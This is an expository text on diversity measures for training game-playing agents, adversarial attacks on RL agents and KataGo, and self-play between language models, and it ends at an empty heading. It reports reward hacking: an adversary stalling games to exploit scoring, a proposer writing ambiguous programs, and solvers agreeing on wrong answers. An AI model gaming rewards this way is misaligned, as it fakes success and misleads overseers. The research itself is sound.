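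Payoff diversity can also exist with almost no behavioral diversity. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players count to 99 before they throw, a rock player and a paper player take the same action in 99 of 100 steps. A measure that averages over steps would score them as nearly identical, even though rock beats scissors and paper loses to it. Some behavioral difference is still necessary, since two agents that act identically in every situation have the same expected payoffs.

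Which differences matter depends on the purpose. Balduzzi and colleagues deliberately left out differences in behavior that don't change the results, and had no interest in agents that "lose in new and surprising ways". Leaving out these differences would be a mistake in a cooperative game, because teams with equal scores can follow different conventions and fail when their members swap partners.

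### Effective diversity

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed effective diversity in 2019. If pᵢ is agent i's weight in a Nash equilibrium of the payoff matrix, then

effective diversity = Σᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ × max(payoff(i, j), 0)

Effective diversity is the average margin by which the first of two agents drawn from the equilibrium beats the second, counting a loss as 0. If there are several equilibria, the measure uses the one with the highest entropy.

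Rock, paper and scissors each have a weight of one third, so there are nine equally likely pairings. The first agent wins three of them by 1 point, which gives an effective diversity of 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second rock doesn't change this, because the two rocks split the same one-third weight, and neither does adding beginners, because they have no weight in the equilibrium. The measure also depends on how decisive the wins are. If rock beat scissors only 60% of the time, and likewise for the other two pairings, each winning pairing would be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the effective diversity would drop to 0.07.

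When one agent beats all the others, it has all the weight. It can only meet itself, and the effective diversity is 0.

The same paper turned the measure into a training method, rectified PSRO. Plain PSRO trains against the whole equilibrium, but the rectified version trains each agent in the equilibrium only against the agents it already beats or ties, so that it builds on its strengths. Balduzzi and colleagues argued that working on weaknesses would make the agents more alike, since training rock to beat paper pushes it towards scissors. Their method produced stronger populations than plain PSRO in two games about dividing up resources. AlphaStar's league instead made its main agents practice most against the players they lost to.

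### Expected cardinality

Effective diversity does not count agents outside the equilibrium, even though a weak agent may have an unusual skill or lead to a stronger agent later. *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games* (Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues, 2021) proposed a measure that includes every agent. Despite the word "behavioural" in the title, the measure uses payoffs rather than actions.

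It relies on a determinantal point process, which physicists first used to describe particles that repel one another. The process draws a random subset from a collection in such a way that similar items rarely appear together. Here the items are agents, and two agents are similar if their rows in the payoff matrix M are similar. The calculation has three steps:

1. Compute L = M Mᵀ. Each entry multiplies two agents' payoffs against each opponent and adds up the products.
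2. Give every subset of agents a probability proportional to the determinant of its part of L. This determinant is the squared volume of the box that the agents' payoff rows span.
3. Calculate the average number of agents in a subset drawn with these probabilities, which is the expected cardinality.

Two copies of an agent have identical rows, which span no area, so the copies never appear in the same subset. For rock, paper and scissors, L has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else.

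| Agents in the subset | Number of such subsets | Determinant of each | Total probability |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/16 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6/16 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 9/16 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average size is (6/16 × 1) + (9/16 × 2) = 1.5. The three throws never all appear together because their rows add up to zero, so any two rows determine the third.

For larger populations, listing the subsets would take too long, but the expected cardinality also equals the sum of λ/(1 + λ) over the eigenvalues λ of L. The eigenvalues here are 0, 3 and 3, which gives 0 + 3/4 + 3/4 = 1.5 again.

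Adding a copy of a strategy changes this measure slightly, as when a second rock raises it from 1.5 to 1.67. The measure also depends on the scale of the payoffs, so populations should be compared on the same scale. Rock, paper and scissors would score 0.86 if the matrix contained win rates minus one half instead of +1 and −1.

### What happens when X joins

With X in the population, every agent's row has a squared length of 3, and the four rows are at right angles. L is therefore 3 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each agent appears in the random subset with probability 3/4, so the expected cardinality is 4 × 3/4 = 3.

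| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality |
|---|---:|---:|
| All rock | 0 | 0 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| Two rocks, paper, scissors | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| Rock, paper, scissors, X | 0 | 3 |
| All X | 0 | 0 |

Adding X lowers effective diversity from one third to 0 but doubles expected cardinality. Effective diversity falls because it measures the variety among agents that are still worth using, and with X available there is no reason to use the others. Expected cardinality rises because it measures the variety in the whole table, and X's row of wins differs from every existing row.

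Expected cardinality also depends on the size of X's advantage. If X beat each throw by ε instead of by 1, the expected cardinality would be 1.5 + 6ε²/(1 + 3ε²). An advantage of 0.01 would raise it only to 1.5006, but would still reduce effective diversity to 0. An advantage that small could easily be a sampling error, so a sudden collapse in effective diversity is worth checking with more matches.

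A legitimately strong agent could produce the same readings as X. If three chess beginners beat one another in a cycle and a master who always beats all three joins them, the payoff matrix is the same as the one with X. A falling effective diversity combined with a rising expected cardinality suggests that one agent has overtaken the rest with a new pattern of results, but someone would have to watch its games to find out how. If training then discards the old agents and fills the population with copies of X, both measures drop to 0, as they do for a population in which every agent plays rock.

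Rewarding diversity can also speed up the discovery of an exploit. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a version of the game in which X beats each throw by only 0.4. Rectified PSRO gets stuck there. It trains rock against rock and scissors, where another rock would average 0.5 and X only 0.4, so it has no reason to add X. The same is true for paper and scissors. Expected cardinality favors X, because adding X raises it to 2.15 and adding a copy of an existing throw raises it only to 1.67. (Plain PSRO would also find X, given enough training.)

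Perez Nieves and colleagues treat this as a success because X is a legitimate strategy in their example. In a game where X is a bug, the same reward would lead training to the bug. This could help developers find bugs before release, but it means a diversity reward offers no protection against rule exploits.

### Policy space diversity

A measure based on payoffs depends on which opponents are in the table. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) show how this can favor the wrong agent in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*. Their argument concerns earlier diversity methods, which try to enlarge the gamescape, the set of all payoff rows that mixtures of a population's agents can produce.

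In their example, player 1 has upgraded throws that also beat the ordinary throw of the same name. Upgraded rock, for instance, beats rock and scissors and loses to paper. Player 1's population contains ordinary scissors, upgraded rock and upgraded paper. Player 2's contains rock, paper and an even mixture of the two, but no scissors. The last column below gives the average that player 1 can then guarantee against any opponent in the full game.

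| Agent to add for player 1 | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors | Guaranteed average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | | | | 1/5 |
| Upgraded scissors | −1 | +1 | +1 | 1/3 |
| Even mixture of rock and upgraded rock | +0.5 | −1 | +1 | 1/5 |

Upgraded scissors is the better addition, but it gets the same results as ordinary scissors against rock and paper, so it looks like a copy. The mixture has a new pattern of results and enlarges the gamescape, but it is useless because the population already contains upgraded rock, which does at least as well against every throw. Yao and colleagues also warn that trying to enlarge the gamescape can encourage agents to lose on purpose, since unusual losses count as diversity.

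They therefore measure how an agent acts. Policy space diversity is the distance between a new agent's behavior and the closest behavior that a mixture of the existing agents can produce:

distance(π) = min over mixtures m of the average over situations of Σₐ π(a) log(π(a)/m(a))

Here π(a) is the probability that the new agent takes action a, and m(a) is the probability that the mixture does. Suppose agent A throws rock, paper and scissors with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, and agent B with probabilities of 10%, 80% and 10%. A new agent with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10% is the even mixture of A and B, so its distance is 0. An agent that throws scissors 80% of the time and the others 10% each has a distance of 1.36, because every mixture of A and B throws scissors only 10% of the time.

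During training, a new agent's reward is its payoff against the current equilibrium plus λ times this distance, so a larger λ puts more weight on being different. Finding the closest mixture exactly is difficult, so Yao and colleagues sample some mixtures and use the closest of those.

They prove that enlarging the set of behaviors a population can produce never increases its population exploitability, which is the exploitability of its least exploitable mixture. This is a modest advantage over the gamescape. No added agent can increase population exploitability, just as none can lower relative population performance, so the proof doesn't show that the most distant agent is the best one to add. For example, the rock player who taps the table first would be far from the existing agents but contribute nothing.

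### The spinning-top hypothesis

How much diversity a healthy population should have depends on how well its agents play. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) suggests that the strategies in most games people enjoy form a spinning top, with height representing skill and width representing the number of cycles. The bottom is narrow because few strategies lose to everything. The middle contains many mediocre strategies with different weaknesses, so cycles are common. Near the top, players have fewer weaknesses for a particular style to exploit, and results depend mostly on skill.

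The paper proves that the middle is very wide. Suppose each player can send n bits of information through its moves while both a win and a loss remain possible. Then 2ⁿ strategies can use their early moves to identify themselves, look up who is supposed to win, and play to win or lose accordingly. Any pattern of wins and losses is possible among them, including a single cycle through all of them. In tic-tac-toe this works for 47 strategies. In Go, players can exchange at least 1,000 bits by placing stones on their own halves of the board, which gives a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. But nobody would play like this, and the proof doesn't show that the top is narrow.

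In simulations, Czarnecki and colleagues generated about 1,000 agents for each of several small board games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and Go on boards of up to 4 × 4. The agents were search programs with different search depths and random seeds, and some tried to lose.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" uses Nash clustering to measure a game's width (how non-transitive it is) at each level of skill. The method works in rounds, like iterative maximal lotteries. Each round finds a Nash equilibrium among the remaining agents, groups those with positive weight into a cluster, and removes them. In all the board games, the clusters were largest at middling skill and smaller at both ends.

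They also counted cycles of three agents. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 everywhere else. The diagonal of A × A × A gives the number of three-agent cycles through each agent. For rock, paper, scissors and X, the diagonal entries are 1, 1, 1 and 0. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so one cycle passes through each of the three. None passes through X, because no agent beats it. The same method fails for longer cycles in general, since going round rock, paper and scissors twice would count as a cycle of six.

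The narrow top may come partly from how the researchers chose the agents. The programs used their random seeds only when the search didn't determine the move, so programs that searched deeper had less room to differ, and the researchers removed duplicates. Strong agents with the same search method could therefore look alike even if the game allowed many strong styles. An invented game with only 161 strategies had the same shape, and it avoids this problem because the researchers could include every strategy.

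Some games don't fit this pattern. In Colonel Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of units among several fields, the clusters kept growing as skill increased. Kuhn poker seemed to behave similarly. Strong players have to be unpredictable in both games, but the tables contained only strategies that never randomize, so playing well requires a mixture of many of them.

The payoff matrix of about 900 agents from AlphaStar's StarCraft II league also had the shape of a spinning top. But none of those agents was trying to lose, so one would expect only the upper half. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that the earliest agents look like deliberate losers because the league trained every later agent to beat them and never trained the early agents to defend themselves. The shape therefore reflects how DeepMind trained AlphaStar and not necessarily StarCraft itself.

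### Reading a fall in diversity

If a game has this shape, successful training should eventually reduce diversity. A population that starts out playing poorly passes through the wide middle and then approaches the narrow top. Agents that begin by imitating people start higher up and may skip much of the middle.

Another experiment by Czarnecki and colleagues suggests that variety matters most while a population is still improving. They started with a population of the weakest agents in a table, then repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but those above a certain size, which varied between games, reached the strongest agents in almost every experiment.

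A fall in diversity late in training is therefore weak evidence of a problem. It is more worrying when the agents are still mediocre, because many competing styles should exist at that level. Skill has to be measured independently, for instance with held-out opponents. Suppose effective diversity falls from 0.3 to 0.05. If the win rate against held-out opponents meanwhile rises from 40% to 80%, the population may be approaching the highest skill levels, although a rule exploit could produce the same rise. If the win rate stays at 40%, the population has probably settled on a narrow style.

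In a game like Blotto, the same fall would be suspicious even late in training, because good play requires more variety as skill increases. The fall would matter less if each agent could randomize. An agent that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability can't be exploited in the ordinary game, but a population containing only this agent scores 0 on both payoff measures.

### Does diversity reduce exploitability?

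Diversity is neither necessary nor sufficient for low exploitability. The even randomizer achieves low exploitability without a varied population. Well-tuned self-play doesn't keep a varied population either, yet it was less exploitable than PSRO in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. A population of rock, paper and scissors is diverse by both payoff measures but loses every match to X. The practical question is whether rewarding diversity makes PSRO work better.

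Perez Nieves and colleagues tested their method on 28 payoff tables from real games, treating each table as a complete game. The method never did worse than the existing versions of PSRO, and its exploitability approached zero in almost every game. For AlphaStar's table, it needed fewer than 50 of the 888 agents. These tests are easier than real training, though, because the strategies already exist.

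Yao and colleagues found that policy space diversity reduced exploitability more than the other methods they tested on the same AlphaStar table, in Leduc poker and in five-card Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In eight-card Goofspiel, tracking exact exploitability took too much computation, so they compared win rates. Agents trained with policy space diversity won 58% of games against plain PSRO, 63% against a version that trains several responses in parallel, and 64% against rectified PSRO. Plain PSRO beat rectified PSRO 61% of the time. Rewarding effective diversity therefore seems to have made the agents worse in this game, although win rates are a poor measure of worst-case performance.

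A later comparison by other researchers was less favorable. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* tested policy space diversity with four rules for choosing the mixture that new agents train against. The table gives estimated population exploitability in 13-card Goofspiel, averaged over four runs. "Early" means after 19 million steps of play, and "late" after 154 million.

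| Rule for the training mixture | Plain PSRO, early | With diversity, early | Plain PSRO, late | With diversity, late |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.579 | 0.670 | 0.193 | 0.211 |
| α-Rank | 0.459 | 0.599 | 0.178 | 0.160 |
| Projected replicator dynamics | 0.667 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 0.309 |
| Equal weights | 0.500 | 0.554 | 0.230 | 0.149 |

(Projected replicator dynamics is the rule from the original PSRO paper that keeps a minimum weight on every agent.)

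Rewarding diversity made the population more exploitable early on under every rule, perhaps because agents gave up some playing strength to be different. By the end, it had clearly reduced exploitability under two rules, but the differences under the Nash and α-Rank rules were smaller than the variation between runs. The paper concludes that favoring diverse additions isn't reliably effective on its own.

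Its own method, Global PSRO, chooses new agents by their effect on the population:

1. Train a batch of candidates, each against a different mixture of the existing agents.
2. For each candidate, estimate how exploitable the population would be if it joined. This involves training an opponent against the population's least exploitable mixture.
3. Add the candidate that gives the lowest estimate, together with the opponent trained to test it.

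With the same number of steps of play, Global PSRO's estimated exploitability in the 13-card game was 0.305 early and 0.046 late, less than a third of the best late figure in the table. Most of the improvement came from how it selected among candidates. When the researchers picked one of the same candidates at random, performance dropped sharply in the smaller games where they tested this.

Rewarding candidates for policy space diversity before the selection step helped most in Leduc poker, with smaller or inconsistent gains in other games. Diversity thus seems more useful for generating candidates than for deciding which ones to keep.

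Global PSRO's inventors ran this comparison themselves. The figures for the 13-card game depend on trained opponents that may have missed some weaknesses. Global PSRO would also add a rule exploit to the population, since adding X to rock, paper and scissors would reduce population exploitability from 1 to 0.

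## Adversaries trained against strong agents

League exploiters look for weaknesses while the main agent is still learning. The same approach can test an agent that has finished training. Researchers freeze the agent, train a new opponent against it and measure how often the opponent wins. They usually call the frozen agent the victim and the new opponent the adversary.

As in PSRO, freezing the victim turns the adversary's training into a single-agent problem. The trained adversary approximates a best response, so in a two-player zero-sum game its score is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

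### Winning without standing up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as the victims, which had trained for at least 680 million.

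The blocker from the original training run won 47% of its games against the runner. The adversary won 86% without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched. Blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so odd behavior alone wasn't enough to confuse the runner.

To find out why the adversary won, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of the blocker with a fixed, typical starting position.

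| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the blinded runner |
|---|---:|---:|
| From the original training run | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

A blinded runner does worse against an ordinary blocker, but the adversary almost never beats it. The adversary therefore wins by affecting what the runner sees rather than by blocking its path.

The attack was weaker where the rules limited it. In sumo wrestling a player loses by falling over, so the adversary learned to kneel in the center of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. It did much worse still when the wrestlers had four legs. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling fewer of the numbers the victim observes (15 instead of 24), though four legs presumably also make a wrestler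 harder to topple.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained runner won at least as often as the first had. It used a different method, lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Adding search

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, gave the adversary a tree search. Unlike local best response, which is specific to poker, their approximate best response learns its own evaluation of positions and works in almost any two-player zero-sum game:

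1. Use the victim's known strategy to calculate how likely each hidden situation is, such as each hand of cards.
2. Draw situations with those probabilities and search ahead from them, using a neural network to evaluate positions.
3. Play the move that the search favors, then train the network on the search results and the outcome of the game.

Against agents trained by a standard learning algorithm, the method found 93% of the exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in liar's dice, two games where exploitability can be computed exactly. In a simplified version of Texas hold'em, the method was compared with local best response on three very weak players.

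| Victim | Share found by the learned adversary | Share found by local best response |
|---|---:|---:|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Moves at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Local best response does well against the caller because it assumes that its opponent always calls. Neither method always gives the higher bound, so it makes sense to run both and keep the higher one.

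In chess, the adversary learned from scratch and could exploit a version of the program AlphaZero from early in its training. Later versions beat the adversary every time, so it had no wins to learn from. In Go, it succeeded against a strong AlphaZero by exploiting the scoring rules, though it needed more training when AlphaZero searched more. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and then both sides passed, which ends the game. AlphaZero predicted a win, and would have won under human conventions, because people remove "dead" stones that can't escape capture before they count. It lost because the game was scored the way most computer Go programs score it, with those stones left on the board.

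The method is also slow. It took 150 seconds for Leduc poker, compared with 30 microseconds for an exact calculation, so it is worth using only where exact calculation is impossible. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a faster alternative, MADRID, which searches for situations that a trained agent handles badly instead of training an adversary. But such a situation is weaker evidence than a lost match unless an opponent can steer the agent into it.

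### A warning from Diplomacy

Low exploitability does not guarantee good results in games with more than two players. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe and can gang up on one another. Researchers who train agents for the game have warned that agents that unite against any player who deviates can look hard to exploit while playing badly.

Suppose seven copies of an agent shuffle their armies aimlessly and each ends up with one seventh of the points. If any player does something else, the other six attack it. An adversary that replaces one copy and deviates is soon eliminated with 0 points, so it gains nothing by deviating and the measured exploitability is 0. But a single copy among six competent players would still shuffle its armies, and no other player would help it punish them.

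An adversary test in such a game therefore needs a companion test in which one copy of the agent plays with unfamiliar agents, as in some Melting Pot scenarios.

### Beating KataGo

The robots in the first experiments were not especially good at their games, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) tested a much harder target, KataGo, which was the strongest Go program available to the public and had learned mainly by self-play. KataGo picks moves by searching ahead with a neural network, and researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

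The adversary trained against KataGo started with random weights, because one that started as a copy of KataGo might simply have learned to play better Go. It first played early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever its win rate passed a threshold. This schedule was meant to avoid the problem Timbers and colleagues had in chess. The adversary could query KataGo's network to predict replies but had no access to the network's weights.

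Training the first adversary used 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo, and the adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It led KataGo to pass too early, when the computer scoring rules put the adversary ahead. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

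A new adversary attacked the repaired version of KataGo and exposed a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at 99% for most of the game and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

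This "cyclic" adversary won 973 of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits. If it played both colors equally often, KataGo's exploitability was at least 0.973 − 0.027, or about 0.95 out of a possible 1. More search by KataGo lowered the adversary's win rate, but the adversary still won 36 of 50 games at 10 million visits, which takes over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

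The adversary beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, which identifies its strategy as an exploit. Its win rate against KataGo alone wouldn't, because a better Go player could also have beaten KataGo. Since KataGo beats amateurs, the three form a cycle, like rock, paper and scissors. Nash clustering, which Czarnecki and colleagues used to argue that games become more transitive as skill rises, would put all three in one cluster.

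Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and once won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. People have since used the same attack on several other leading Go programs.

### Three defenses

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, 0.08% at first, from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defense and two others by training new adversaries against each.

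One adversary beat the December 2023 network with an entirely different exploit, the "gift" attack. KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier board positions forbids the recapture. Wu added positions from this attack and from a new ring attack to the training data, and both attacks stopped working almost completely. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which beat the May 2024 network with a larger, oblong ring. In summarizing the first defense, they say that further training raised the original adversary's win rate from 0% back to 92%, but they don't state a search budget alongside that figure. The win rate against the May 2024 network was lower at high search budgets: 75% at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

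For the second defense, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, the defender reliably beat every adversary it had trained against, as long as it searched a little, but it still lost to the next adversary in the series. It also lost to a fresh adversary that started from an early checkpoint, before the ring attack had emerged, and never played the intermediate defenders. The fresh adversary also learned to capture a ring, and with under 5% of the defender's total compute it won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096 visits.

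The third defense replaced the type of neural network.

| Defense | Adversary | Compute, as a share of the defender's | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | Original ring attack | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Original ring attack | 10% | 10 million | 72% |
| Added positions, 2023 | Gift attack | 6% | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, 2024 | Larger ring | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
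| Nine rounds | Fresh start | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Next in the series | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

(The 10% is a later estimate by Tseng and colleagues. Wang and colleagues had put it at 14%.)

### What the transformer test ruled out

KataGo and the other vulnerable programs whose designs are public use convolutional networks, which analyze the board by combining information from small neighborhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, which fails when the group loops back on itself. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid this mistake.

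Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch, only on its own self-play games. At high search budgets it plays about as well as top professionals, and it won two of three games against professional players. The original adversary, which had never played against it, still won 2.5% of games at 512 visits, and a retrained adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9%, although Black was winning. Moving a single stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7%, which correctly favored Black.

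Convolution therefore isn't necessary for the weakness. Self-play is the most likely remaining cause, since an agent that plays only against itself has little incentive to build rings that neither side can attack. But the experiment doesn't prove this, because the transformer had only 16 layers and shared KataGo's input features, output layers and search method as well as its training procedure. A more direct test would be to train the same network with a league or PSRO, then attack it with the same budget.

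The gift attack may have another cause. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, first suspected convolutions but dropped the idea after the transformer result. The commenter thought the newer attacks looked more like a horizon problem, in which the collapse is too many moves ahead for the network to detect.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

No published attack appears to have trained a new adversary against any KataGo network newer than May 2024, so the robustness of current networks is uncertain. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026), the notes for a software release in May, list experimental support for training transformers but no change aimed at rings. This is weak evidence about robustness, because defensive positions are added through the training data, not the software. Based on the record so far, the known attacks would probably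 mostly fail against current networks, and a new attack would probably take some compute but succeed.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Shin started with a two-stone handicap and had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. He avoided fights, secured territory and won that game by 11.5 points. His victory concerns ordinary strength, whereas Pelrine's win, in which the program had the nine extra stones, depended on a specific blind spot.

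### Reporting an adversary test

A win rate means little unless we know how much compute the adversary used, because an adversary that used more than its victim might simply be the better player. The comparison also depends on what the victim's total includes. In the nine-round experiment, the fresh adversary took 1,401 GPU-days to train, under 5% of the defender's 28,296. But most of the defender's total went into training the original KataGo, a superhuman program. Retraining it over the nine rounds took only 282 GPU-days, about a fifth of what the adversary used.

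Every win rate should be reported with the victim's search budget, preferably as a curve of win rate against budget. Against the fresh adversary, the nine-round defense looks like a failure when the victim uses 512 visits but a success at 4,096. The adversary's own search matters too. Tseng and colleagues checked that this adversary wasn't winning merely by searching more, and it still won 13% of games with no search.

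A small sample of games gives only a rough estimate of an adversary's win rate. Winning 36 of 50 games is compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%, and an adversary that loses 50 games in a row might still have a true win rate of 5%.

A failed attack is especially hard to interpret. Three adversaries in the nine-round experiment did poorly against the defenders they trained on, which made those defenders look robust, but the last adversary in the series beat all of those defenders. Training can also stall for a long time and then suddenly succeed, as it did for the original ring attack. The starting point also matters. An adversary that began as a copy of KataGo made no progress in 50 million training steps. Several attempts from different starting points are therefore more convincing than one long run, and a report should include the failed attempts.

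Researchers should also watch the games, because an adversary may exploit the test instead of the victim. While learning the gift attack, one adversary began prolonging games to the move limit, where the software scored the unfinished board. At one point, over half of its games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues first scored such games as losses, then as worse than losses, and the behavior then disappeared.

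How easily people can repeat an attack indicates how simple the weakness is. Pelrine used the larger ring to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on the third attempt. Another ring attack took more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and the gift attack worked only when KataGo barely searched. A related check is whether a person could have avoided the victim's mistake. An amateur could have done so in all of these attacks, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring.

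### Average strength and the worst case

A program that loses to such a poor player can still be good at Go, just as Polaris was skilled at poker despite being exploitable. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns.

Average strength and worst-case strength can move in opposite directions. As the transformer trained, it became stronger but more vulnerable to the original ring attack. The nine-round defender became harder to exploit but lost 66% of its games to the undefended KataGo at 4,096 visits. A perfect player would not face this tradeoff, so it comes from the training methods rather than the game.

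KataGo beats people and other programs, which is good evidence of skill and means its strategy isn't degenerate in the sense of winning only within its training population. The adversary's strategy is much closer to being degenerate in this sense. The exploit does show that KataGo lacks a general ability to tell when a group of stones is safe. Beginners can learn to defend a ring from a short explanation, but KataGo still failed when the shape changed, even after training on many examples.

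How much this weakness matters depends on how many opponents know the ring attack. Suppose KataGo always beats players who don't know it and loses 97% of its games to players who do. KataGo then wins 99.9% of its games if one opponent in a thousand knows the attack, but only 3% if they all do.

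## Self-play between language models

Language models learn to reason partly by practicing on problems whose answers a computer can check. When people supply these problems, a model that keeps improving eventually runs out of useful ones. In self-play, the model can produce more by acting as both a proposer that writes tasks and a solver that attempts them.

### How the proposer-solver loop works

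1. The proposer writes a task, such as a short program and an input for it.
2. A checker, such as a Python interpreter, finds the correct answer.
3. A filter decides whether the task joins the training pool.
4. The solver makes several attempts.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both roles. The solver earns a reward for correct answers, and the proposer earns one for tasks that the solver finds difficult.

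A common reward for the proposer is 1 − s, where s is the share of attempts that succeed. If two of eight attempts succeed, the proposer gets 0.75. Many systems give no reward when every attempt fails, since the task may be impossible.

Writing a program and predicting its output are different skills, so this game is asymmetric, unlike chess or rock-paper-scissors. It also isn't zero-sum, because an impossible task can leave both sides with nothing. The proof that copies of an agent win half their games therefore doesn't apply.

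The solver's success rate is still a poor measure of progress because the proposer can make tasks harder as the solver improves (the Red Queen effect). Both roles can also earn high rewards from worthless tasks, much like the teacher and student in Pollack and Blair's "mediocre stable states".

### Seven runs with and without a filter

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward or the filter keeps this loop from degenerating. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the printed output of Python programs it had written. The filter ran each program twice and admitted it only if both runs worked and gave the same output. With the filter off, any response in a readable format was admitted.

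The experiments tested two rewards for the solver. The first was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second was the fraction of 16 attempts that gave the same answer. If 12 of the 16 attempts answer "7", each of those 12 earns 12/16 = 0.75, whether or not 7 is right.

The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solver's accuracy. Pu and colleagues measured that accuracy against either the program's real output or the output that the proposer claimed it would have. The last two columns below give accuracy on test problems.

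| Filter | Proposer's answer key | Solver's reward | Python | Twin task |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| On | Real output | Correctness | 71% | 61% |
| On | Real output | Agreement | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 67% | 60% |
| Off | Real output | Correctness | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Correctness | 0.6% | 58% |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's claim | Agreement | 0.7% | 18% |
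| Model before training | | | about 14% | about 53% |

All four Python runs without a filter collapsed, ending far below the model's starting accuracy. With the agreement reward, the solver learned to give the same answer in every attempt. Pu and colleagues tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its agreement reward. If all 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, the reward is 1, the accuracy is 0 and the difference is 1.

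In both unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, the gap reached about 1.0 within about 200 training steps. Judged by reward alone, the solver would have looked nearly perfect. It also could not recover, because the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group average, so identical rewards provide no learning signal. With the filter on, the gap stayed near zero even when neither role's reward used the real output.

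The runs that rewarded correctness collapsed for a different reason. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, how decimals were displayed, or side effects. No answer to such a program is reliably correct, so the solver learned little from the reward. These programs are close to a rule exploit, because a task that no one can answer reliably looks difficult and earns the proposer a high reward.

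The twin task removes this ambiguity by using a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables, in which every accepted program has exactly one whole-number answer. Without a filter, the solvers rewarded for correctness stayed near their starting accuracy, and only those rewarded for agreement collapsed. Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without a filter, but this holds only where tasks can be ambiguous. The twin task's language already excludes much of what the filter would remove.

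The twin test had 150 problems, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points. The drops to 38% and 18% are therefore clear, but the rises to around 60% are less certain.

Surprisingly, in the unfiltered Python runs with the agreement reward, the solver collapsed faster when the proposer's reward used the real output. Pu and colleagues suggest that this proposer wrote cleaner programs, on which the solver's attempts could more easily converge. But in the twin task, the run with the real output ended at 38% and the run without it at 18%, so using the real output may not always make things worse.

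### A filter that leaks

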